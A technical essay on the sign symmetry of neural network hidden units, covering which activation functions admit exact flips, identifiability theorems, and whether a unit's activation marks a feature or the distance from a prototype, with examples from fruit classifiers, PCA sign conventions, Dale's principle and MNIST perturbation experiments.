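Placing a fixed negation after a hidden layer and retraining would not show whether the layer's activations represent intensity or distance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) explains that if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussians, applying a fixed rotation or reflection to the activations leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged. The matrix D is such a reflection, so the next layer learns weights with the opposite signs.

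That statement is about plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight separately. Rotating the coordinates can therefore change how Adam trains a network. Elhage and colleagues found that certain coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values, even though the transformer's architecture doesn't favour any coordinates, and they tentatively attributed this to Adam. Sign flips don't affect Adam's training in this way, because Adam divides each update by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients, and a flip changes a gradient's sign but not its size. Two networks that start as mirror images therefore remain so throughout training.

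Replacing h with K − h is different because it also shifts the activation. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (Peng, Zheng and Liu, 2026) reports on networks in which each layer subtracts its mean activation from all its units. This subtraction is linear, so an ordinary network could reproduce the result exactly by adjusting its outgoing weights, but training still went differently. The language model GPT-2 Small ended with a loss about 0.01 lower than without the subtraction. An image classifier learned more slowly at first but reached better test accuracy in the end.

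They trace part of the effect to how sharply the loss curves as the outgoing weights change. For a single unit with squared error and no trainable bias, this curvature is the average squared activation. Over the three inputs in the example, it is 4.33 for both h and −h, but 3.33 for 3 − h. For K − h, it is lowest, at 1.56, when K equals the mean activation, 5/3. Only the shift changes the curvature. An experiment that compares h with K − h may therefore find a difference in accuracy that comes from the average activation, not from which end marks the prototype.

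A pure negation matters only if no trained weights follow it, because those weights could undo it. In 2025, Oursland negated the outputs of the last layer, immediately before the softmax. The correct class still needs the largest logit, so its output must be the smallest before the negation.

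## Which activation functions make the flip an exact symmetry

Negating a unit's incoming weights and bias changes its pre-activation from z to −z, so its output becomes f(−z) instead of f(z). The flip is an exact symmetry if changing the outgoing weight v and the next layer's bias can restore the unit's original contribution, v·f(z), for every input.

Every function splits in exactly one way into an even part e, with e(−z) = e(z), and an odd part o, with o(−z) = −o(z):

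e(z) = (f(z) + f(−z)) / 2 and o(z) = (f(z) − f(−z)) / 2.

Since f(−z) = e(z) − o(z), there are two ways to write the original contribution in terms of the flipped unit:

v·f(z) = v·f(−z) + 2v·o(z),

v·f(z) = −v·f(−z) + 2v·e(z).

If the flip keeps the outgoing weight, it leaves a remainder from the activation function's odd part. If it negates the outgoing weight, the remainder comes from the even part. When the remainder is zero, nothing more needs to change, and when it is a constant, the next layer's bias can supply it. Any other remainder depends on the input, so a bias cannot supply it.

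Theiss and colleagues use this split to classify the 21 scalar activation functions in JAX, a machine-learning library. Six have a constant even part, nine have an odd part that is a straight line through zero, one (the identity) has both properties, and five have neither. The table covers the common cases and adds two even functions.

| Activation function | f(−z) | New outgoing weight | What the next layer must add |
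|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, identity | −f(z) | −v | nothing |
| Absolute value, Gaussian exp(−z²/2) | f(z) | v | nothing |
| Sigmoid | 1 − f(z) | −v | v, through its bias |
| ReLU, GELU, SiLU | f(z) − z | v | v·z |
| Leaky ReLU, with slope α below zero | f(z) − (1 + α)z | v | (1 + α)·v·z |
| ELU, which is exp(z) − 1 below zero and z above | no such formula | v or −v | a curved function of z |

### Functions with an exact flip

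Replacing z with −z in the formula for tanh swaps exp(z) and exp(−z), which reverses the sign of the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged. So tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), and negating w, b and v together leaves the unit's contribution unchanged. For example, 1.5·tanh(2x − 1) at x = 1 is 1.5 × 0.7616 ≈ 1.142. The flipped unit contributes −1.5·tanh(1 − 2x), which is −1.5 × (−0.7616) ≈ 1.142. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) credit this symmetry to 1993 work by Chen and colleagues.

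The absolute value and the Gaussian depend only on the size of z, so the outgoing weight stays as it is.

The flip is an exact symmetry for both kinds of function, but it affects interpretation differently. Flipping a tanh unit reverses the order of its activations, so the inputs that activated it most now activate it least. An absolute-value unit's activations don't change when it is flipped. They are lowest on the unit's hyperplane whichever sign its weights have, so this symmetry doesn't make the direction of its activations arbitrary.

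For the sigmoid,

f(−z) = 1 / (1 + exp(z)) = exp(−z) / (1 + exp(−z)) = 1 − f(z).

The original contribution is therefore v·f(z) = −v·f(−z) + v. With v = 2 and z = −1, the original unit contributes 2 × 0.269 = 0.538, and the flipped one contributes −2 × 0.731 + 2 = 0.538. This flip also reverses the order of the activations. But it changes the next layer's bias, so a training penalty on the squares of all weights and biases can be lower for one version. The same penalty is equal for both versions of a tanh unit, because squaring removes the signs.

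Theiss and colleagues consider only flips about z = 0, so their classification misses at least one exact flip. They list ReLU6, a ReLU cut off at 6, among the five functions with neither property. But ReLU6 has an exact flip about z = 3, because f(6 − z) = 6 − f(z). So changing w to −w, b to 6 − b and v to −v, and adding 6v to the next layer's bias, gives the same output for every input. ELU has no such centre, because it is curved everywhere below zero and straight everywhere above.

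### The linear remainder of ReLU, GELU and SiLU

These three functions have the form f(z) = z·s(z), where s rises from 0 to 1 and s(z) + s(−z) = 1. For ReLU, s is a step from 0 to 1 at zero. For GELU it is Φ, and for SiLU it is the sigmoid. It follows that

f(z) − f(−z) = z·s(z) + z·s(−z) = z.

The original contribution is therefore v·f(−z) + v·(w·x + b). In numbers,

1.5·ReLU(2x − 1) = 1.5·ReLU(1 − 2x) + 3x − 1.5.

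At x = 0, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.5 + 0 − 1.5 = 0. At x = 1, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 0 + 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

The next layer's bias can supply the −1.5 but not the 3x, because that layer's only inputs are the hidden activations. The flipped unit can't supply the 3x either, since its output is zero for every x above 0.5. Negating the outgoing weight doesn't help, because the remainder is then v·|z|, which has a bend.

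A spare hidden unit can help if the inputs have a limited range. Suppose x is a pixel value between 0 and 1. Then ReLU(x) = x, so a spare unit with an incoming weight of 1, no bias and an outgoing weight of 3 adds the missing 3x. The repaired network gives the same output as the original for every possible image, although their outputs would differ for negative x. A ReLU layer with spare units can therefore use the opposite orientation without changing the network's output on the data, but changing signs alone is not enough.

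### Flipping several ReLU units together

When several ReLU units flip at once, their remainders add up. For a single output, the total is

(v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …)·x + (v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ + …).

If the first sum is zero, only a constant is left, and the bias can supply it. With several outputs, the first sum must be zero for each one.

Theiss and colleagues give an example with three units that together compute a tent, a function that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1:

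ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

All the incoming weights are 1, so the first sum is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The constants also cancel, since 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Flipping all three units therefore requires no other change, and the new network is

ReLU(−x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x).

| Input x | Activations before the flip | Activations after the flip | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
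| −0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A researcher looking for the inputs that activate each unit most strongly would describe the first network's units as detectors of large positive numbers and the second's as detectors of large negative ones. Both networks need all three of their units, because the tent has three bends and a ReLU unit can produce only one. Flipping only one or two of the units would leave an extra multiple of x in the output.

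Unlike the tanh flip, this one does not just reverse the order of each unit's activations. The first unit outputs 1.5 at x = 0.5 and 3 at x = 2, but its flipped version outputs zero at both, and the information that distinguishes the two inputs moves to other units.

Trained weights will rarely satisfy the zero-sum condition exactly unless the units come in mirrored pairs. In ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), which equals |z|, flipping both units just swaps them. One of the two XOR formulas in the last section is such a pair. In the other, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), flipping both units leaves a remainder of −x₁ − x₂ + 2, which the next layer can't absorb.

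### Why a skip connection doesn't supply the remainder

A skip connection, also known as a residual connection, adds a layer's input x to its output with a fixed weight of 1. It can't supply the remainder, because the remainder needs x with a weight that depends on the flipped unit.

For y = x + 1.5·ReLU(2x − 1), the skip connection would have to carry 4x instead of x to repair the flip. Without that change, the flipped version is x + 1.5·ReLU(1 − 2x), which equals 1.5 at both x = 0 and x = 1.5, while the original equals 0 and 4.5. No later layer can restore the difference, because it receives the same number for both inputs.

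Changing the size of the outgoing weight as well can avoid this:

y = 4·(x + 0.375·ReLU(1 − 2x)) − 1.5.

Every later layer that reads the sum must then multiply it by 4 and subtract 1.5, and every later layer that adds to the sum must divide its contribution by 4. With many inputs, the factor 4 becomes the matrix I + vwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and v is the list of the unit's outgoing weights. This repair works only if the matrix is invertible. It also generally fails in current language models, because they normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it, and the next weights can't undo the effect of uneven stretching before normalisation.

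A trainable linear connection from x to the output, however, could absorb every ReLU flip, because its weights could change by exactly the amount of the remainder.

### Gated units

The units discussed so far have one list of incoming weights. A gated unit has two, g for the gate and u for the linear term, and its activation is the product

h = f(g·x)·(u·x).

Llama-3.1-8B, whose neurons the first section described, uses SiLU for f and has no biases in these terms. The flip that works is to negate u and v and leave g alone:

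v·f(g·x)·(u·x) = (−v)·f(g·x)·(−u·x).

In a gated unit with activation f(g·x)(u·x), the flip is an exact symmetry for any f, because it negates u and the outgoing weight but leaves the gate f(g·x) unchanged. Suppose f is SiLU, g·x = 2 and u·x = −3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −5.28. Negating u changes it to 5.28, and negating the outgoing weight as well keeps the unit's contribution the same.

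Negating g instead changes the gate to SiLU(−2) = −0.24 and the activation to 0.72. The original activation minus this one is −6, the product of g·x and u·x. This product is quadratic in the input, so even a trainable linear connection couldn't supply it.

Gated SiLU units therefore have the same sign freedom as tanh units, while ordinary SiLU units don't. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 gated units, so it has 2¹⁴³³⁶ equivalent choices of sign. The flip doesn't change what a unit adds to the residual stream, so skip connections and normalisation don't interfere with it. Trained gated units take both positive and negative values, and the architecture doesn't determine which end is positive.

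### Intertwiner groups

Flipping a sign is one of many linear changes that can be made to a layer's pre-activations. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, ask which of these changes the next layer can undo. Let z now be the list of a layer's pre-activations and σ the operation that applies f to each entry. The intertwiner group of f consists of every invertible matrix A for which there is an invertible matrix B with

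σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z.

Multiplying the next layer's weights by B⁻¹ then restores the network's output, so each member of the group gives a parameter symmetry.

Godfrey and colleagues prove that, for nonlinear f that is differentiable except at finitely many points, A can only reorder the units and multiply each by a number. Differentiating the equation with respect to zⱼ gives

f′((Az)ᵢ)·aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ·f′(zⱼ).

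If row i of A had two non-zero entries, aᵢⱼ and aᵢₖ, changing zₖ while holding zⱼ fixed would change the argument on the left but leave the right side constant. The slope f′ would then have to be the same everywhere, making f a straight line. For any other f, we only need to find the scalars a and b that satisfy f(az) = b·f(z) for all z.

| Activation function | Allowed factors a | Matching b |
|---|---|---|
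| ReLU, leaky ReLU | any positive number | a |
| Gaussian | 1 and −1 | 1 |
| Power zᵈ, with d at least 2 | any non-zero number | aᵈ |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 1 |
| GELU | 1 | 1 |

For the identity function, the group contains all invertible matrices. Godfrey and colleagues don't list tanh, but the same method works for tanh. Suppose tanh(az) = b·tanh(z) for every z. As z grows large, b must equal the sign of a. Comparing slopes at zero gives a = b, so the only allowed factors are 1 and −1.

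The sigmoid flip, f(−z) = 1 − f(z), involves a constant, but the definition used by Godfrey and colleagues only allows multiplication by a matrix B. This is why the sigmoid row seems to contradict the exact flip shown above. With a = −1, the equation at z = 0 reads 0.5 = 0.5b, so b must be 1, but at z = 1 the left side is then 0.269 and the right side is 0.731. The networks they study have biases that could supply the constant, so the sigmoid flip is a symmetry of those networks even though the definition leaves it out.

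*Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) defines an affine symmetry as a weighted sum of stretched and shifted copies of f that equals a constant for every input. This includes the sigmoid's flip, f(z) + f(−z) = 1, but excludes the ReLU identity f(z) − f(−z) = z, because its right side is linear rather than constant. Some affine symmetries don't involve a flip. For a ReLU cut off at 1, f(z) = ½f(2z) + ½f(2z − 1), so two units can replace one, and repeating the replacement produces ever larger networks that compute the same function.

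Godfrey and colleagues also tested the ReLU group on a five-layer image classifier. They transformed one layer's pre-activations, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering with positive scaling than after a random rotation. This result supports the theory, but the experiment doesn't measure how a sign flip alone affects accuracy, because the first transformation contains no flips and the second mixes all the units.

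In another experiment, they joined the early layers of one trained classifier to the later layers of another trained from different random weights. The connection could only reorder the units and scale them by positive factors. Accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers, so separately trained ReLU networks match fairly well without any change of sign. An unrestricted linear connection did better. Some of the gap could come from units with opposite orientations, but it could also come from features that the two networks spread over several units in different ways.

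Skip connections restrict the group further. Godfrey and colleagues show that the symmetry carries over to a residual network if the transformation is the same at both ends of every skip connection. Flipping the sign of one residual stream coordinate therefore means flipping it at every layer the connections join. Units inside a block can still have their own symmetries.

### Are there any other symmetries?

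Identifiability theorems address whether a network's function determines its weights, apart from a known list of symmetries. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann proved in 1992 that reordering hidden units and flipping their signs are the only symmetries if the network is irreducible. A network is irreducible if no unit has all-zero incoming weights or all-zero outgoing weights, and no two units have the same incoming weights and bias up to sign. Otherwise, other weight changes also preserve the function. For example, a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights, and two identical units can divide their total outgoing weight in any proportion.

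*Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives an elementary proof. Tanh units whose incoming weights and biases differ, up to sign, are linearly independent, meaning a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero. If two irreducible networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives zero, so each unit in one must cancel a unit in the other. The networks only need to agree on a small open region of inputs, because tanh is smooth enough that a network's values there determine its values everywhere.

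An irreducible layer of n tanh units has 2ⁿ choices of sign and n! possible orders. Bioli and colleagues show that every combination changes the weights, except flipping no signs and keeping the original order, so there are exactly 2ⁿ·n! distinct copies. Two units have 8 copies, and ten have 3,715,891,200. Each unit has one sign in half of the copies and the opposite sign in the other half. These results also hold for the sigmoid, since it equals (1 + tanh(z/2))/2.

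Their main results also cover networks that are only approximately equal in function. If a sequence of tanh networks approaches the function of an irreducible network with the same number of units, the weights in the sequence stay bounded. Together with identifiability, this means that networks close enough to an irreducible one in function are also close to it in weights, after suitable sign flips and reordering of units.

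They also show that in a network with one input and one output, a flip can't change the sign of the product of w and v, because it negates both. The functions of irreducible networks of this kind with n units form n + 1 separate families, according to how many units have a positive product. The function therefore determines whether a unit raises or lowers the output as the input grows, but not whether the unit's own activation rises or falls. With more inputs or outputs there is only one family, but a flip still leaves the products of incoming and outgoing weights unchanged.

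For deep tanh networks, Fefferman proved in 1994 that reordering hidden units and flipping their signs are again the only ways to change the weights without changing the function, under conditions that hold for typical weights. Vlačić and Bölcskei removed those conditions and settled a problem that Fefferman had left open. Their theorem covers feed-forward networks of any architecture, including those with skip connections, as long as every unit contributes to the output. It assumes that the function is known for every input, and many more networks can agree on a finite training set.

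ReLU networks have different symmetries. Multiplying w and b by a positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023) prove in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* that, under a stated condition, two networks of the same architecture that agree on a suitable set of inputs must have the same weights up to this scaling and the reordering of hidden units, so sign flips are not among the symmetries.

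Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network's function consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, where some unit's pre-activation crosses zero. A bend's position determines the unit's hyperplane but not the side on which the unit is active. With the same outgoing weight, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) bend in the same place and by the same amount. They differ only by the linear remainder, which changes the slopes of the flat pieces. In the tent network the remainders cancel, so the slopes don't determine the orientation either, and the network can't satisfy the theorem's condition.

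Theiss and colleagues turn this into a test for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Two such networks are equivalent under the symmetries they list exactly when they have the same total bend at every hyperplane and the same remaining linear function. The orientation of the units affects only this linear function, and only through the sum over all units.

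## Why activations alone do not fix what a unit means

For many ReLU networks, the function determines on which side of its hyperplane each unit is active. That side need not contain the unit's feature. The feature could be on the inactive side, in which case the activation measures how far an input is from it. The argument that activations can't decide between these readings has three premises:

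1. An interpretation based on activations alone uses only the map from inputs x to the unit's activation h(x).
2. The same map can feed different next layers, and a high activation can be evidence for a class in one of them and against it in another.
3. Whether h marks the presence of a feature or the distance from it depends on how the next layer uses h.

If all three are true, two networks can have the same map but need different readings. A method that uses only the map gives both the same reading, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

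Together with the data, the map from inputs to activations determines a unit's top inputs, how often the unit is zero, how its activation correlates with other units', and which images a search will synthesise for it. The incoming weights add no further information, because they are just another description of the map.

### Two output layers on one hidden layer

Suppose a hidden unit receives the diameter d of a fruit in centimetres and computes h = ReLU(d − 2). A researcher freezes the unit, so that further training can't change it, and trains two separate output layers on its activation. One recognises oranges and the other recognises cherries. Each has a single logit, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. Training could produce these logits:

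orange logit = 2h − 9 and cherry logit = 3 − 2h.

| Fruit | Diameter | h | Orange logit | Probability of orange | Cherry logit | Probability of cherry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry | 2 cm | 0 | −9 | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Plum | 5 cm | 3 | −3 | 0.05 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Orange | 8 cm | 6 | 3 | 0.95 | −9 | 0.0001 |

The activations are the same in both networks. In the orange network, a high activation is evidence that the fruit is an orange, so the intensity reading fits. In the cherry network, the activation h is how many centimetres larger the fruit is than a 2 cm cherry, and zero is the best match, so the distance reading fits. A researcher who saw only the activations would name the unit after oranges in both networks.

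The activations are enough to establish that the unit measures size, whatever the next layer does with it. This does not refute the third premise, because the activations don't show whether the feature is being large or being small. A researcher could adopt the convention that the high end is the feature for every unit, but that would not justify the usual conclusion that a low activation means nothing relevant is there.

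The sign of a single outgoing weight doesn't determine how h is used either. Suppose the frozen layer has another unit, k = ReLU(d − 5), and a new output layer recognises plums with the logit 2h − 4k − 3. This logit is 3 for the plum and −3 for the cherry and the orange. The weight on h is positive, but the fruit with the highest h is not a plum. How h is used therefore depends on the whole next layer.

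### Why fixed incoming weights are not enough

The ambiguity can exist even without a parameter symmetry, which is a change to a network's weights that preserves its function. The fruit example has the ambiguity, but it changes the network's function and keeps the hidden unit's weights the same.

The orange logit is flat below 2 cm and increases above 2 cm. If the network has one hidden ReLU unit, that unit must be active above 2 cm, because a unit active below 2 cm would make the logit flat above 2 cm. The shape of the cherry logit likewise determines which side the unit is active on. Each network's function therefore determines which fruits activate its unit, but the unit should be read differently in the two networks.

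Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give interpretability as one reason to study whether a network's function determines its weights. They write that being able to recover the parameters guarantees that the features in hidden layers can be interpreted. Their theorem does rule out an equivalent network of the same architecture with its units reversed. But the fruit networks show that "guarantees" is too strong if interpreting a feature includes knowing which end of the scale it is on.

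### Sparse activations

Many ReLU units output zero for most inputs. This seems to favour the intensity reading, because a unit that is rarely active looks like a detector of something rare.

However, distance from something very common is also zero for most inputs. In a crate where 99% of the fruits are 2 cm cherries, h is zero for every cherry under either reading. The common inputs don't have to be identical. If z is the number of standard deviations from the mean of a Gaussian cluster along one direction, ReLU(z − 2) is zero for about 97.7% of the cluster and measures how far the other 2.3% lie beyond z = 2.

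Sparsity does limit which distances a unit can measure, because under the distance reading every input with zero activation counts as a match. In MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, each digit makes up about a tenth of the images. A perfect detector of the digit 3 would be active on about 10% of them, whereas a unit measuring distance from the digit 3 would be active on about 90%. If a unit is active on only one input in a thousand, any distance it measures must be from a group containing the other 999.

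Oursland accepts such broad groups for ReLU units. In November 2024 he drew five clusters along a unit's direction. A ReLU unit outputs zero for three of them, while an absolute-value unit has its lowest activation at only one. For a very sparse unit, though, the group at zero is "ordinary inputs", which may have little in common, so a description of what activates the unit is more informative. Sparsity is a good reason to examine the active inputs first, but the next layer could still use zero as the sign of a match.

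### Is the dispute only about words?

Anyone who knows h also knows −h, so the two readings carry the same information.

A theorem in Oursland's December 2025 paper shows how little the choice can matter. For distances d₁, …, d_K, let L = log(exp(−d₁) + … + exp(−d_K)). Then

∂L/∂dⱼ = −rⱼ, where rⱼ = exp(−dⱼ) / (exp(−d₁) + … + exp(−d_K)).

If exp(−dⱼ) is proportional to the likelihood of the input under cluster j, and all clusters are equally common, then rⱼ is the probability that the input came from cluster j. For distances of 1 and 2, these probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Replacing each distance with a score sⱼ = −dⱼ gives ∂L/∂sⱼ = rⱼ. This changes neither the probabilities nor the updates to the weights that produce the distances or scores. Oursland notes that the identity holds whatever the dⱼ represent.

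He still prefers distances because he argues that the exponential is the only way to turn a Mahalanobis distance back into the density it came from. This is true of half the squared distance, but not of the distance d itself. Along one direction, exp(−d) gives a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. So calling a logit a negative distance doesn't by itself determine a probability model.

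Once a researcher knows the whole network and the data, no further fact can settle whether a unit's activation measures intensity or distance, and to that extent the dispute is about words. But a researcher who chooses a reading before examining the next layer will make different predictions depending on which one they choose.

The most immediate difference is which inputs count as typical. They are oranges under the intensity reading and cherries under the distance reading, so any description based on them will also differ.

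The two readings also extrapolate differently. A 25 cm watermelon has an activation of 23. On the intensity reading, it should be an exceptionally clear orange, which matches its orange logit of 37. On the distance reading, it is very unlike a cherry, which is correct and implies nothing about oranges. But the distance reading fails for small fruits, because a 1 cm currant has an activation of zero, which would make it a perfect cherry.

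Interventions can also distinguish the two readings. Suppose the fruit is an orange and a researcher sets h to zero, a common form of ablation. If h marks a feature, this should only remove the feature, but if h is the distance from a cherry, it should make the orange a perfect match for a cherry. In the cherry network, the probability of a cherry rises from 0.0001 to 0.95, as the distance reading predicts. Setting an activation to zero therefore does not always just remove information.

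### One activation with opposite uses

A single network can have both fruit outputs, with the hidden unit's outgoing weights set to 2 for orange and −2 for cherry. The unit's activation is then evidence for orange and a distance from cherry, so neither reading is right for the unit as a whole. The same is true of the prototype for the digit 8 in Li and colleagues' network.

The retina contains a natural example, which Ichinose and Habib (2022) describe in *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system*. Photoreceptors release the neurotransmitter glutamate continuously in the dark and less in the light. They signal to bipolar cells, which come in two kinds with different glutamate receptors. OFF bipolar cells become more active when glutamate increases, so they respond to darkness. ON bipolar cells have a receptor that reverses the sign, so they respond to light. More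 glutamate always means less light, but that doesn't make either light or darkness the one feature that photoreceptors detect.

In a deep network, the next layer usually consists of hidden units too. A positive weight from one hidden unit to another means that an increase in the first raises the second, but a high value of the second has no fixed meaning either. Labels give large values a meaning only at the output. To find out how a network uses a hidden unit, a researcher has to trace its effects to the output, and those effects can reach the same output along several paths with opposite signs.

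### How statisticians choose a sign

Statisticians have a similar problem with principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which it varies most. One way to compute these directions is singular value decomposition, which writes a table of data as a sum of terms σuvᵀ. In each term, σ is a positive number, v is a direction and u lists the position of each data point along it, up to scale. Because

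σuvᵀ = σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ,

the data can't determine the sign of v. If no two components have the same σ, these sign choices are the only freedom, as *σ-PCA* (2023) explains.

*A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* (2019) considers regressions that use the components as inputs. Flipping a component's sign also flips its regression coefficient, so the prediction stays the same, just as a next layer can compensate for a flipped unit. But if the signs change between runs, the coefficients change sign too, and an analyst can no longer interpret them or follow them over time.

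Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007) demonstrate the problem with face photographs in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*. They repeatedly drew 200 of 265 photographs at random and computed the principal components, which can themselves be displayed as faces. In some runs, the second component, and occasionally the third, came out as a photographic negative. In another example, every entry in a table of drinking habits, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries was positive, but every entry of the first component was negative.

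Their solution is to point each component toward the majority of the data. They square each data point's position along the component, give the square the same sign as the position, and add up the results. Positions of 3, 2 and −1 give 9 + 4 − 1 = 12, which is positive, so the component keeps its sign.

Other fields use different rules to choose the sign. In factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden factors, *There is No Rotational Indeterminacy in the Approximate Factor Model* (2024) requires certain diagonal entries of a matrix to be positive. For electrical recordings of the brain, *A tutorial on generalized eigendecomposition for denoising, contrast enhancement, and dimension reduction* (2021) suggests making the electrode with the largest absolute value positive, or flipping the sign for any subject whose sign differs from the majority's. Without such a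 rule, a well-known positive brain response can appear negative. Bro and colleagues dismiss the largest-entry rule as ad hoc, but with both rules, readers know where the sign came from.

Sometimes the sign doesn't matter. Independent component analysis can separate two voices recorded by two microphones by assuming only that the voices are statistically independent. In *Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) recovered two such signals with their signs reversed, and they consider this sign ambiguity unimportant in most applications.

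These sign choices are exact symmetries, as they are for tanh units, so a convention can settle them. But a convention can't identify the feature end of a ReLU unit. Bro and colleagues' rule would always keep the existing sign of ReLU activations because they are never negative. That result comes from the activation function and would be the same for the orange and cherry networks.

### Restricting the signs of weights

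A designer can restrict the weights before training instead of choosing a sign afterward. If outgoing weights can't be negative, a higher activation can never lower an output, so the cherry logit can't fall as h rises. The network then needs a different hidden unit, such as ReLU(5 − d), which is active for small fruits. The logit 2·ReLU(5 − d) − 3 is 3 for the cherry and −3 for the plum and the orange.

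Requiring non-negative weights does not limit what a softmax output layer can compute, because only the differences between a unit's weights affect the output. Weights of 2 for orange and −2 for cherry are equivalent to weights of 4 and 0, and any softmax layer can be rewritten this way without negative weights.

Dale's principle, a weaker restriction from neuroscience, says that a neuron either excites all the cells it signals or inhibits all of them. Some neurons are exceptions. *Distinct release properties of glutamate/GABA co-transmission serve as a frequency-dependent filtering* studies neurons that release both glutamate, which usually excites, and GABA, which usually inhibits. Units in artificial networks normally have both positive and negative outgoing weights.

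*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) imposes the principle by writing the weights between hidden units as W = QD. Q has no negative entries, and D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for each excitatory unit and −1 for each inhibitory one. Since W h = Q(D h), a layer obeys Dale's principle exactly when flipping the signs of some activations can make all its outgoing weights non-negative. The fruit unit with weights of 2 and −2 does not obey it, because flipping its sign only swaps the two weights.

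Dale's principle prevents a unit from having opposite direct effects, but it doesn't determine how to read the unit's activation. An inhibitory unit's activation could measure distance from what its targets represent, or it could mark the presence of something incompatible with what they represent.

Earlier networks with this restriction often trained poorly. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to fixing D in advance, so they let training choose which units are inhibitory. Their network matched the accuracy of an unrestricted one on 20 tasks that test memory and decision-making, which suggests that tasks of this kind don't require units that both excite and inhibit.

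Neurons also can't have negative firing rates. Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, therefore represent the difference between two inputs by a pair of channels:

on = max(x₁ − x₂ − θ, 0) and off = max(x₂ − x₁ − θ, 0),

where θ is a threshold of zero or more. With θ = 0, inputs of 5 and 3 give an on value of 2 and an off value of 0, and swapping the inputs swaps the channels. All connections from these channels to the next layer are excitatory, so a negative difference reaches it as positive activity in the off channel. The price is two channels for every ordinary hidden unit.

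Even when each neuron has a fixed type, its type doesn't determine its overall effect, because an excitatory neuron can excite an inhibitory one. Parisien, Anderson and Eliasmith, in *Solving the problem of negative synaptic weights in cortical models*, use this to convert networks with mixed signs into networks that obey Dale's principle. They raise all the weights into a target neuron until none is negative, then subtract the excess through a group of inhibitory neurons. With weights of 3 and −2, for example,

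3h₁ − 2h₂ = 5h₁ + 0·h₂ − 2(h₁ + h₂).

The direct weights are now 5 and 0, and an inhibitory unit that computes h₁ + h₂ does the subtraction. The second unit lowers the target as much as before, but it no longer has any negative outgoing weights. In simulated feedforward networks, the conversion changed the error by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

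## Experiments meant to show that networks measure distance

The arithmetic of a hidden unit fits both readings, so Oursland ran experiments. In November 2024 he altered the hidden values of trained networks to see which changes reduced accuracy. In February 2025 he trained networks whose outputs had to be either large or small for the correct class. Both studies used MNIST digits and networks with one hidden layer.

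### Altering hidden values after training

For the first study, Oursland trained 20 networks with ReLU hidden units and 20 with absolute-value units, using the whole training set in each of 5,000 steps. On average, the ReLU networks correctly classified 98.33% of the training images and 95.61% of new images. The absolute-value networks correctly classified 99.99% and 95.29%.

He then replaced every hidden pre-activation z with

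min(s·z + t, c),

where s scales the value, t shifts it and c caps it. The rest of the network stayed the same. He measured accuracy on the training images, because he wanted to disturb the features that the network had learned from them.

Oursland expected distance features to lie near zero and intensity features to lie at high values. Scaling and clipping should then damage a network that relies on intensities, and shifting should damage one that relies on distances. For a shift of p percent, he added that share of the unit's range r and shrank the scale to match, so that zero moved to p·r but a value of r stayed at (1 − p)·r + p·r = r. (He prints the scale as (1 − p)·r, but that would alter the network even at p = 0.)

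| Change to the hidden values | ReLU accuracy (%) | Absolute-value accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33 | 99.99 |
| Scale to 1% | 75.33 | 94.76 |
| Scale to 10% | 98.10 | 99.98 |
| Scale to 1,000% | 98.33 | 99.99 |
| Clip at 50% of the maximum | 98.14 | 99.60 |
| Clip at 10% of the maximum | 87.56 | 71.05 |
| Shift by −3% of the range | 98.13 | 97.86 |
| Shift by +2% | 98.14 | 98.85 |
| Shift by +10% | 96.31 | 81.40 |
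| Shift by +25% | 81.60 | 23.43 |
| Shift by +100% | 9.41 | 9.78 |

Oursland reports that accuracy held for scaling between 10% and 200% and for clipping down to half the maximum. Accuracy fell for shifts outside −3% to +2% in the ReLU networks and outside ±1% in the absolute-value networks. He concluded that both kinds of network rely mainly on distances.

### Why scaling does so little

For any positive s, ReLU(s·z) = s·ReLU(z) and |s·z| = s·|z|. Scaling all the hidden units by s therefore changes the logits from V h + b to s·V h + b. Without the output bias b, scaling multiplies every logit by s, so the largest logit stays the largest. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so it can't change, whatever the activations mean.

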